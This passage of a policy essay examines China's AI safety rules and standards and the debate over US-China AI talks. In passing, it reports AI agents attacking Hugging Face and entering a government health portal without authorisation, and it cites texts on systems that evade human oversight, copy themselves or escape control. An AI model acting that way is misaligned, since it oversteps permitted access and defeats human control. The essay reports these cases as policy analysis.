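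Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's good work and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some and also promoted official ones. The test was small, but the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites several studies in which Chinese models refused or reshaped political questions, including questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that Chinese chatbots are censored.

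Colville also infers that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of what the 2024 safety commitments mean by safety, because many of the companies behind the commitments helped with the standards. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had read the same commitments as evidence of agreement about catastrophic risk. The overlap in companies fits either reading, since a firm can test for subversion to get its licence and also test for dangerous abilities because its engineers worry about them. We would need to know what the companies test to decide between the two readings. Colville himself thinks that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks.

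The claim appears more briefly in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) wrote that ideological control and regime security are "core to what constitutes 'AI safety'" for Beijing. She bases this on tests of Chinese models and the 2023 rule about socialist values. She does not examine the technical standards or the advisory texts on catastrophic risk, because her essay is mainly about why so few people in China protest against AI.

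Wang cites the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned about a proposed national digital identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. A government that punishes criticism of surveillance is unlikely to list surveillance among the risks of AI. Wang does not prove a claim as strong as "core", but the word leaves room for other concerns, and she writes that catastrophic risks make some cooperation between the two countries necessary.

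### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first released in September 2024, mentions catastrophic risk by name. According to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the framework is meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

Specialists disagree about how seriously that version treated the worst dangers. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on these risks, said at the time in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the treatment of frontier risks (those from the most advanced models) was "substantial". Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the first version was "super high level" and very light on such subjects.

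The second version, published in September 2025, added a class of risk for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The first had divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. The second also graded risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies, lists these changes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

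Sheehan and Singer found the strongest statement yet about weapons from a Chinese government body. Its drafters warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. That advice is not binding, whereas the national standard requires a company that wants its chatbot approved to filter calls for separatism out of its training data.

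The second version also deals with loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control as its first principle, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They do not explain how developers should ensure that these controls work on a system that resists them, which is the hard part of the problem. Still, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered this attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

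Sheehan and Singer think that Beijing wrote both versions mainly for readers at home, though there is some evidence that it also had foreigners in mind. TC260 issued both in English as well as Chinese, and Hong told China Daily that the second showed China's openness to cooperation. But the regulator released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations the week after. The first version had already led to standards, including rules on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after the second came out, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its grading system into a formal standard.

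Both authors also stress that political content is still among the nearly thirty risks the framework covers. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect that to change. Sheehan says he asked people involved in the second version what its passages on safety meant for policy, and they told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

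By 23 September 2026 there was a third version, which Concordia AI analysed ahead of Xi's meeting with Trump. Earlier that month, Concordia AI had reported that the regulator was flagging loss-of-control risks and the use of AI in biology.

### Emergency planning

Planning for accidents has produced less. A week after the second version of the framework, TC260 released practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. They are advisory and do not explicitly deal with frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The revised Cybersecurity Law is binding and mentions AI, but the newsletter describes the revision as a signal of the government's priorities that adds no duties for AI developers and does not address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

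Other official and semi-official texts suggest that catastrophic risk ranks fairly low. China's white paper on arms control raised the danger of AI combined with dual-use chemicals, but left out other weapons and cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but rated this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Many Western officials would have ranked it similarly then, so the rating is hardly a sign of insincerity, but it is evidence against the idea that loss of control is Beijing's top priority.

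Sheehan tentatively explained why Chinese officials were slow to take an interest in weapons risks. American experts quickly imagine foreign terrorists with a bioweapon, he said, while Chinese officials tend to think of terrorists as domestic and worry more about the United States. His fellow guest Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, rejected this. Gewirtz said that the Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst, and that officials were probably unconcerned because they assumed AI adds little to existing dangers, an assumption that may be changing.

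### Zhou Bowen's standards group

If catastrophic risk is to get into rules that companies have to follow, it will probably come through a working group on AI that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reported. Its chairman is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that Sheehan regards as one of the most safety-minded organisations in China. Researchers there have studied the dangers directly: Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed advanced models across seven areas of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Zhou was among them. (His standards group is separate from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's self-described counterpart to Western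 AI safety institutes.)

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China (2026). His four vice-chairmen include one from the computer emergency response team and one from the Ministry of Public Security's research institute, so bodies responsible for information control and policing help lead the group. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Siemens. The group considered 16 proposed national standards at a second meeting in May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

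Two of the group's projects are mandatory standards. One covers companion chatbots, and the group's leaders expect its approval in April 2027. The other covers agents on phones, computers and the cloud. The Cyberspace Administration proposed it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting. The standard would require human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring, and a way to block abnormal behaviour and shut an agent down in an emergency. Some members objected that nobody has clearly defined an "agent" and that binding rules might come too early for a young technology.

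An emergency shutdown requirement comes closest, among China's binding and planned rules, to addressing loss of control. But its drafters are at least as concerned with agents that leak data, spend money or misuse permissions. The AI Safety in China newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. It links the report to warnings about OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent. Those warnings are far from the extreme cases that worry some Western scientists.

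### From what systems say to what they do

These projects are part of a wider change that Concordia AI described in its 2026 report on Chinese AI safety. According to Thorbecke's summary, the spread of agents has shifted Chinese concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do. She added that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

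The finding is good evidence against describing Chinese AI policy from the 2023 measures alone. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a rule about what systems can do might address harms such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and academic papers don't bind companies. Regulators have added the new concern to the old one, and the 2023 measures and the 31 risks remain in force.

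Company practice lags behind the papers. Only five of China's ten leading developers had published any safety test results alongside a release in the past year, according to the same Concordia report. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the level of American companies' testing. He partly blamed the rules, saying that Chinese companies already have so many obligations to their government that they are slow to add voluntary tests. If he is right, the priority on regime security may also hold back testing for catastrophic risks, because the staff and money used to prove that a chatbot is politically reliable could have gone into checking whether it can help build a weapon.

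### The whole, the first priority or one part

Beijing means more by AI safety than regime security. Most of the 31 risks have little to do with the Party, and a government that cared only about its own survival would have had no reason to tell developers to keep missile data out of training. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always be under human control, as Thorbecke reported.

In China's binding rules, political reliability is better described as the first priority than as one part of safety among several, which is close to what China Media Project concluded about the standards. A company must show that its chatbot is politically reliable to bring it to market, but for now it does not have to prove anything about bioweapons. The order is less clear in the advisory texts. Sheehan and Singer do not claim to know how Beijing ranks the risks in the framework, and officials themselves may not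 have decided.

The two concerns also overlap, which the critics seldom discuss. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". A ruling party that insists on controlling everything has a selfish reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. That motive would not make Beijing's idea of safety more liberal, but it might make its interest in preventing loss of control more dependable than its interest in, for example, transparency. The mandatory standard on agents will be an early test of how strongly Beijing wants to prevent loss of control. Its drafters could publish it with a real shutdown requirement, or companies that want a looser rule could get it weakened.

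## The claim that inviting Beijing legitimises Party control

Chinese regulators did not need foreign approval to put political reliability first. Their binding rules on chatbots took effect in August 2023, a month before Britain confirmed that it had invited China to the Bletchley summit. Anyone who objects that talks legitimise Party control therefore has to show that the talks make Beijing's controls more acceptable abroad.

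No critic has set out the whole argument in order. Assembled from several of them, it has four steps:

1. A Western government invites Beijing to discuss AI safety, which signals that Beijing is a responsible party on the subject.
2. The two sides agree on a text whose important words, such as "safety" or "disinformation", mean different things to each.
3. Chinese officials cite the text, or the meeting itself, at home and abroad as evidence of agreement.
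4. Other governments come to treat Chinese controls on speech as one accepted form of AI safety.

### Who argues each step

The second step has the best support, because China Media Project used Chinese standards to show how much political content the word "safety" can cover. Critics mostly assume the first and third steps. Truss, for example, objected to inviting a repressive state to Bletchley but did not explain what harm the invitation itself would do.

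Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued for something close to the fourth step. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024), they responded to hints that the Biden administration would work with China on AI safety. They predicted that Beijing would define global AI norms in ways that favour its companies and "permit its human rights abuses". But they expected it to do this by "non-market means", which usually means subsidies and state direction of companies, and they did not mention the prestige of a seat at a summit.

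They also expected Beijing to sign agreements and then break them, "probably flagrantly". This is in tension with the legitimation claim, since a government gains less from citing an agreement it has openly broken. Their rule that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed" does imply the first step, because it makes talks a reward for good behaviour.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, is the most senior politician critics could quote. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he had just mentioned CCTV cameras and 5G equipment that such regimes subsidise and export. His warning was about letting a foreign state into a country's information infrastructure. He did not name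 China in that passage, and he began the speech by saying he was not there to talk about AI safety.

Vance did raise censorship, saying that hostile adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech" and promising that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* interprets the speech as an appeal for Europe's help in stopping regimes that want to use AI for repression. A critic who uses the speech to object to safety talks must also claim that talking about risk is a kind of partnering. The administration Vance serves in evidently doesn't think so, or no longer does, because it agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Beijing in September 2026.

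### The wording of the texts

The second step can be tested directly by comparing Beijing's preferred language with the texts it signed and those it did not. China set out that language in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published shortly before the Bletchley summit.

| Text | Did China sign? | Rights | National differences | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Initiative, October 2023 | Its own text | "Rights and interests of humanity" | Sovereignty, internal affairs, "social systems and social order" | Against manipulating public opinion and spreading disinformation |
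| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Human rights, three times | "National circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", twice | Disinformation and deceptive content |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | No | "Democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | Compatible national frameworks | No clause |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | No | Human rights, and international human rights law | "Applicable domestic and international frameworks" | No clause |
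| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | AI that is "human rights based" | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "Information integrity" |

The comparison on human rights favours supporters of talks. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). But China signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which contains it three times, and the Paris statement, whose signatories also endorsed international human rights law. This may have been a small concession, since Chinese officials have their own account of human rights, which puts subsistence and economic development first.

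Texts of this kind have sometimes worked against the governments that signed them. In 1975 Ronald Reagan and other American conservatives opposed the Helsinki Accords because they thought the agreement would legitimise Soviet control of eastern Europe. Reagan did not foresee that dissidents in Moscow and Prague would use its human-rights clauses to embarrass their governments. The parallel is limited, because the Helsinki signatories held follow-up conferences where they could raise violations, and Chinese dissidents have much less room to organise.

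The critics have a stronger case on sovereignty. The Bletchley Declaration does not use the word, but its signatories agreed that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China's list of 31 risks, with its ban on harming the national image, is such a classification. A Chinese official could therefore accurately cite the Declaration in defence of the list.

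But Britain and the United States had their own reasons to want a clause on national circumstances. Neither wished to copy the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into legal categories of risk. The paragraph that first mentions national circumstances also recommends a "pro-innovation" approach, the British government's own slogan for its AI policy that year. The clause's wording resembles the Initiative's call for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", but that does not prove that anybody wrote it for Beijing.

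Both the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration mention disinformation. The Initiative lists it alongside manipulating public opinion and interfering in other countries' "social systems and social order", which could cover a foreign chatbot that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. The Bletchley Declaration mentions disinformation as a risk that advanced AI might amplify but does not define it, so China could sign without changing what it means by the word. Vance would dislike the word in either text. In Paris he also attacked the EU's rules on "so-called misinformation".

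A summit statement meant for many kinds of government to sign will probably omit "democratic values" whether or not China attends. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to protect "democratic values" and the rule of law. Neither phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, so a critic might conclude that Western governments dropped them to get its signature. But the statement that ministers issued in Seoul the next day also omits "democratic values", and China did not sign it. Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates did, and all three had also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

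The ministers' statement was more specific about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. It covered AI systems that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. This might support the view that talks go further without China. But the statement also came six months later, after officials had had more time to work on the subject, and it is hard to tell which explains the difference.

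Unusually, China signed the Paris summit statement while the United States and Britain did not, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). France, Germany and Japan also signed. The statement lists the "2025 World AI Conference", which China hosts each year in Shanghai, among the "next AI milestones" at which the signatories would follow up their commitments (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). This goes further than the passing reference to Xi's Initiative in the British chair's summary at Bletchley, because the governments themselves signed it. Among the summit texts, it is the clearest case of a Chinese forum gaining standing from a Western one, though the signatories endorsed a conference and not censorship.

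The non-binding declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi promotes international cooperation while "respecting national sovereignty", according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Both the United States and China endorsed it, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The phrase would suit Beijing, but China did not have to persuade India or the United States to accept it, because India, the host, has long guarded its own sovereignty and the Trump administration is not keen on international rules for American companies.

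Translation adds a smaller difficulty. The Initiative calls for AI to be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from that year's World AI Conference, lists "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". These are apparently the same four terms, with *anquan* translated as "secure" in one text and "safety" in the other. A foreign official who reads only the Shanghai version would have little reason to think of political security.

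### How Beijing has used the talks

China promoted its definitions before it had a summit to cite. When Xi announced the Initiative, his foreign ministry said the document drew up blueprints for international "discussions and rule-making", according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for the Initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang Jun, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Any member state can make such a request, and China made this one nine days before the Bletchley summit opened.

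Beijing has made use of the official talks with Washington, mainly to present the two countries as equals. In October 2026 a programme by the state broadcaster, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), whose title asks whether the two countries have reached an AI turning point, called the new channel for AI incidents an important breakthrough. It told viewers that people abroad generally expected dialogue and rivalry between these "two AI powers" to decide humanity's fate. It then described American failures: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, another that entered an Australian government health portal, and a US military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. A Chinese viewer would learn that Washington needs Beijing's help with a danger that America created. This message is useful to the Party, as hawks rightly expect. But in its account of the agreement,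 CCTV did not claim that the Americans had accepted Chinese rules on content.

The foreign ministry linked the talks to a wider programme. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and in the same answer said that the UN should have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also referred to the "artificial intelligence" dialogue, avoiding Trump's name for it. The two governments had not agreed on a name for the talks or on what safety meant.

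Beijing passed up at least one chance to advertise American agreement. Trump told reporters after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November that the two would do "joint guardrails" on AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) pointed out that China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Chinese officials may have been cautious about an unwritten promise, but a government that wanted such meetings mainly for the endorsement would probably have made more of this one.

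The statement closest to what the critics fear comes from Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she argued that the two countries sitting down to talk would itself be a major positive signal, whatever they discussed. She also suggested that they exchange best practices, and named algorithms, "deep synthesis" content (such as deepfakes) and agents as areas where China's governance leads the world.

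Sheehan had traced the Chinese rules on algorithms and deepfakes to the Party's worries about information. Li was therefore suggesting that Americans might learn from Chinese expertise in measures that began partly as information control, which is close to the fourth step. The deepfake rules also require labels of a sort that European regulators want, so they do more than control information. Li was also making an offer, which could legitimise Party control only if somebody accepted it.

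Some Western advocates of talks have at least treated China's 2023 generative AI rules as ordinary regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cited the rules as a sign that the two sides could have substantive exchanges, without mentioning the clause on socialist values. In 2023 RUSI analysts introduced the parts of the rules that match Western concerns with the words "idiosyncratic provisions aside", though they had just described the censorship plainly. These omissions are small, and the writers were making other points, but if Chinese controls ever came to look normal, it would be through a habit of leaving out the politics.

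### A shared vocabulary of risk

Another CICIR official has proposed that the two countries agree on what their words mean. Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong, who directs a research centre on technology and strategy there, urged them to build a common language of AI risk before they attempt comprehensive rules. Choi (2026), in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post, gives three of the questions he wanted such a vocabulary to settle:

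- How independently can an AI system act before its autonomy counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- At what point should developers slow or stop training because the risk has grown?

Liu preferred to adapt responses as risks change rather than set fixed "red lines", which he thought too abstract for such a fast-moving technology. He said the two countries need not adopt the same industrial policies or share core technology or model parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But he wanted closer supervision of leading AI companies and more disclosure, starting with American firms because so many of their best models are closed.

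Much of this is hard to call a trap. Western safety researchers have asked for years when training should stop, and none of the three questions mentions political speech. An agreed answer would concede nothing about censorship as long as the definitions describe what a system does, such as breaking into a computer.

Washington would still give something away. If it wrote definitions with CICIR, it would treat a body close to China's security service as a partner on safety, which is the first step of the legitimation argument. Disclosure standards that fell mainly on closed models would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, many of which publish their models. The second question also leaves room for the old ambiguity, because Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, might well count a chatbot spreading a political rumour as a security incident.

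American experts have suggested narrower definitions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under either definition, the channel would not cover political rumours.

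There is also a precedent for working on vocabulary without signing a joint glossary. According to CISS, Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 dialogues, and each side has published three reports of its own on AI terms. Separate glossaries let readers see where the meanings differ without either side endorsing the other's definitions. This approach is a better model than a single agreed list for anyone worried that Beijing will hide disagreement behind a shared word.

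### Whether exclusion creates rival bodies

A common reply to the hawks is that if China is left out of Western forums, it will build its own, where nobody presses it on human rights. The usual example is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

The dates suggest that exclusion from AI safety summits was not the main cause. Beijing had already supported an international institution to govern AI, within the UN framework, in the last paragraph of the Initiative of October 2023, and by then Britain had invited it to Bletchley. When Li made his proposal, China had signed the main declarations of two of the three summits, and the Paris signatories had just named his conference as a milestone.

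Beijing did feel excluded in other ways. The Initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures", which presumably meant American limits on chip sales. China was not a member of the G7, which was writing its own code of conduct for AI developers. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. These grievances may have strengthened the case in Beijing for a new organisation, but an invitation to a two-day summit would not have resolved any of them.

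China also had motives that do not depend on how the West treats it. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar of international relations, urged Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He was giving his own opinion, not describing policy, but a Shanghai-based organisation that helps poorer countries build AI would serve his plan well. Beijing had done something similar in 2022, when it turned the World Internet Conference, an annual event it had hosted since 2014, into an international organisation.

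So the new body would probably have arisen anyway. Excluding China may have affected its form, because in 2023 Beijing wanted an institution under the UN and by 2025 it was offering to host one itself. But the UN route was still open, since the Paris signatories, including China, had just reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

This weakens both the reply to the hawks and the hawks' own case. If Beijing can promote its idea of safety through the UN, a Shanghai conference and an organisation of its own, keeping it out of a meeting in London or Washington does little to stop the idea from spreading. A hawk can answer that Western signatures carry more weight than those Beijing collects by itself. That may be true, and it is why the Paris reference to the Shanghai conference matters more than its length suggests.

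### What would show that legitimation has happened

The strongest evidence for this claim would be a Chinese official answering criticism of censorship by citing a text that Western governments signed. The Bletchley clause on national legal frameworks would suit that purpose well. De la Bruyère, Picarsic, Truss and Vance gave no such example, and the Chinese statements about Bletchley and the September talks contain none.

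Evidence from third countries would matter almost as much. If governments in Africa or South-East Asia adopted political tests for chatbots and cited a summit declaration to justify them, the fourth step would be real. Critics have not produced an example. It would also be hard to separate the effect of a declaration from that of Chinese loans, exports and training, or of those governments' own wish to control speech.

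The claim would also have support if Western governments softened their language to keep Beijing in the talks. The closest example is the absence of "democratic values" from the Bletchley Declaration, but that could be because several other signatories were not democracies either. The invitation also did not stop Sunak's spokesman from calling China authoritarian.

There is a fair amount of evidence for a milder effect, which is that engagement raises Beijing's standing on AI in general. Chinese state media use the talks to present the Party as America's equal, Western signatories helped establish a Shanghai conference as an international event, and a CICIR official has described Chinese content rules as a model to share. A critic who thinks any gain in the Party's standing is bad will count all of these as harms, while most people who favour talks would consider them a modest drawback. That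 disagreement is about values, so the evidence cannot settle it.

The incident channel should test this claim better than any summit declaration. Triolo noted that both governments will have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, so they will need a written definition of an AI incident. If Chinese officials ask for political content to count and Washington agrees, the critics will have an example of talks legitimising Party control.

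## The claim that Beijing uses talks to obtain technology

Some hawks worry that Chinese officials will use safety talks to get American chips and know-how. Their main evidence is the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Several accounts agree that the Chinese delegates there wanted to discuss trade restrictions.

### What each side did in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on the talks six months earlier at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, an American official said beforehand that the two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially advanced systems, and were not aiming at "any particular deliverables".

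Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's summary.

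Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, gives the bluntest American account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote that Washington sent technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Center called his counterparts "professional and courteous" in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), but he too thought they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

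The Chinese summary confirms that export controls came up, since it records a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The Chinese side otherwise spoke in general terms, saying that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and that the UN should take the lead in governing it. The ministry did not mention loss of control.

The accounts differ on who China sent. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies, and only two of them, the foreign ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office, deal mainly with diplomacy. The others were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. We can't tell from an agency's name how much its official knew about advanced models, so McGuire may be right about the people who attended. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting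 U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer has taken part in unofficial talks, reports that some Americans complained privately that the delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials. That complaint is milder and fits the list better.

They also differ on what the Americans raised. McGuire mentions only shared risks. The White House said its delegation had also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, noted that the White House did not say what kind of misuse. Geopolitechs describes misuse as a main American theme. So the Americans brought a grievance too, although theirs was at least about the dangers of AI, the subject of the meeting.

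The American officials explain the Chinese conduct differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" and regarded any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that Beijing was as uninterested in the most powerful AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. A single meeting can't show which explanation is right, because Chinese officials would have steered towards chips whether they sincerely thought loss of control was far-fetched or were only pretending to.

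The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs, the United States convened a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later without inviting China. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Beijing's conduct in Geneva was therefore only one reason the talks lapsed.

### "Chips for safety"

Two months before Geneva, de la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted in Force Distance Times that Beijing would trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. In such a trade, now known as "chips for safety", the United States would relax its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. Critics fear that China would not keep those promises after getting the chips.

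Beijing has certainly sought relief from the controls, but it is less certain whether it has offered safety measures in exchange. Neither government's summary of Geneva mentions such an offer, and the Americans who described the meeting recall complaints rather than a proposal. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that any such deal should be rejected "just as it was rejected in 2024". This suggests that somebody had raised the idea, but he did not say who, or on what terms.

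China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported, without giving a source, that the Chinese delegates also proposed joint AI research and development projects. If so, this would support the critics better than the complaints do, because a joint project could transfer knowledge that export controls on chips do not cover.

In 2026 the most open advocate of loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact was a Western journalist, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations. He had argued in The New York Times that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Domino Theory quotes him calling them "an act of aggression" and urging Washington to consider such a trade.

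Mallaby's case depends on the controls having failed, because Washington would then lose little by giving them up. But McGuire says they have slowed China materially despite loopholes. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and he puts the American lead at eight months. If he is right, chips are the most valuable thing Washington could give away.

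Beijing is known to have won only one relaxation of US export controls, and it came from outside the safety talks. The Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, four months before the two governments agreed to resume a dialogue on AI. Trump said the price was a quarter of the sales revenue. In November, after the new dialogue had begun, the H200 was still the most advanced chip approved for sale to China.

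Even so, the critics have reason to worry that the new talks are part of trade negotiations. The trade round that included the September session on AI also covered tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council, according to Global Times. Officials who handle all these subjects together can easily trade concessions on one for concessions on another. Thorbecke, who favours talks, also wants to keep them apart from the economic contest so that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips".

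Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technology. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. An official who believed this would bring up export controls at a safety meeting as evidence of American motives, without seeking a deal on them.

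### The record of broken promises

McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, drawing on his earlier work on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union's concessions to the United States contributed to its decline. He thinks Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, and so as a trap for the weaker side.

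He also argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, and then signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months. Chinese leaders, he writes, "have no similar experience to draw from".

The history is more complicated than McGuire suggests. Both superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. China also had a nuclear scare. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, its leaders feared an attack so much that many left Beijing. The scare only partly answers McGuire, because it did not lead to an arms treaty with Moscow. During the clashes, a Chinese operator reportedly refused to connect the Soviet premier's call to Mao, which is some reason to doubt that a hotline on AI would work.

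McGuire says that China has a poor record of keeping the arms control promises it does make, but gives no example. Others usually cite missile exports. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan despite having promised to respect international limits on such exports.

Much of his case would hold even if Beijing were perfectly honest. Most countries in second place would have little reason to accept limits that would freeze an eight-month gap if they thought they could close it.

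De la Bruyère and Picarsic rely more on recent broken promises. Their precedents vary a good deal in how closely they resemble AI talks.

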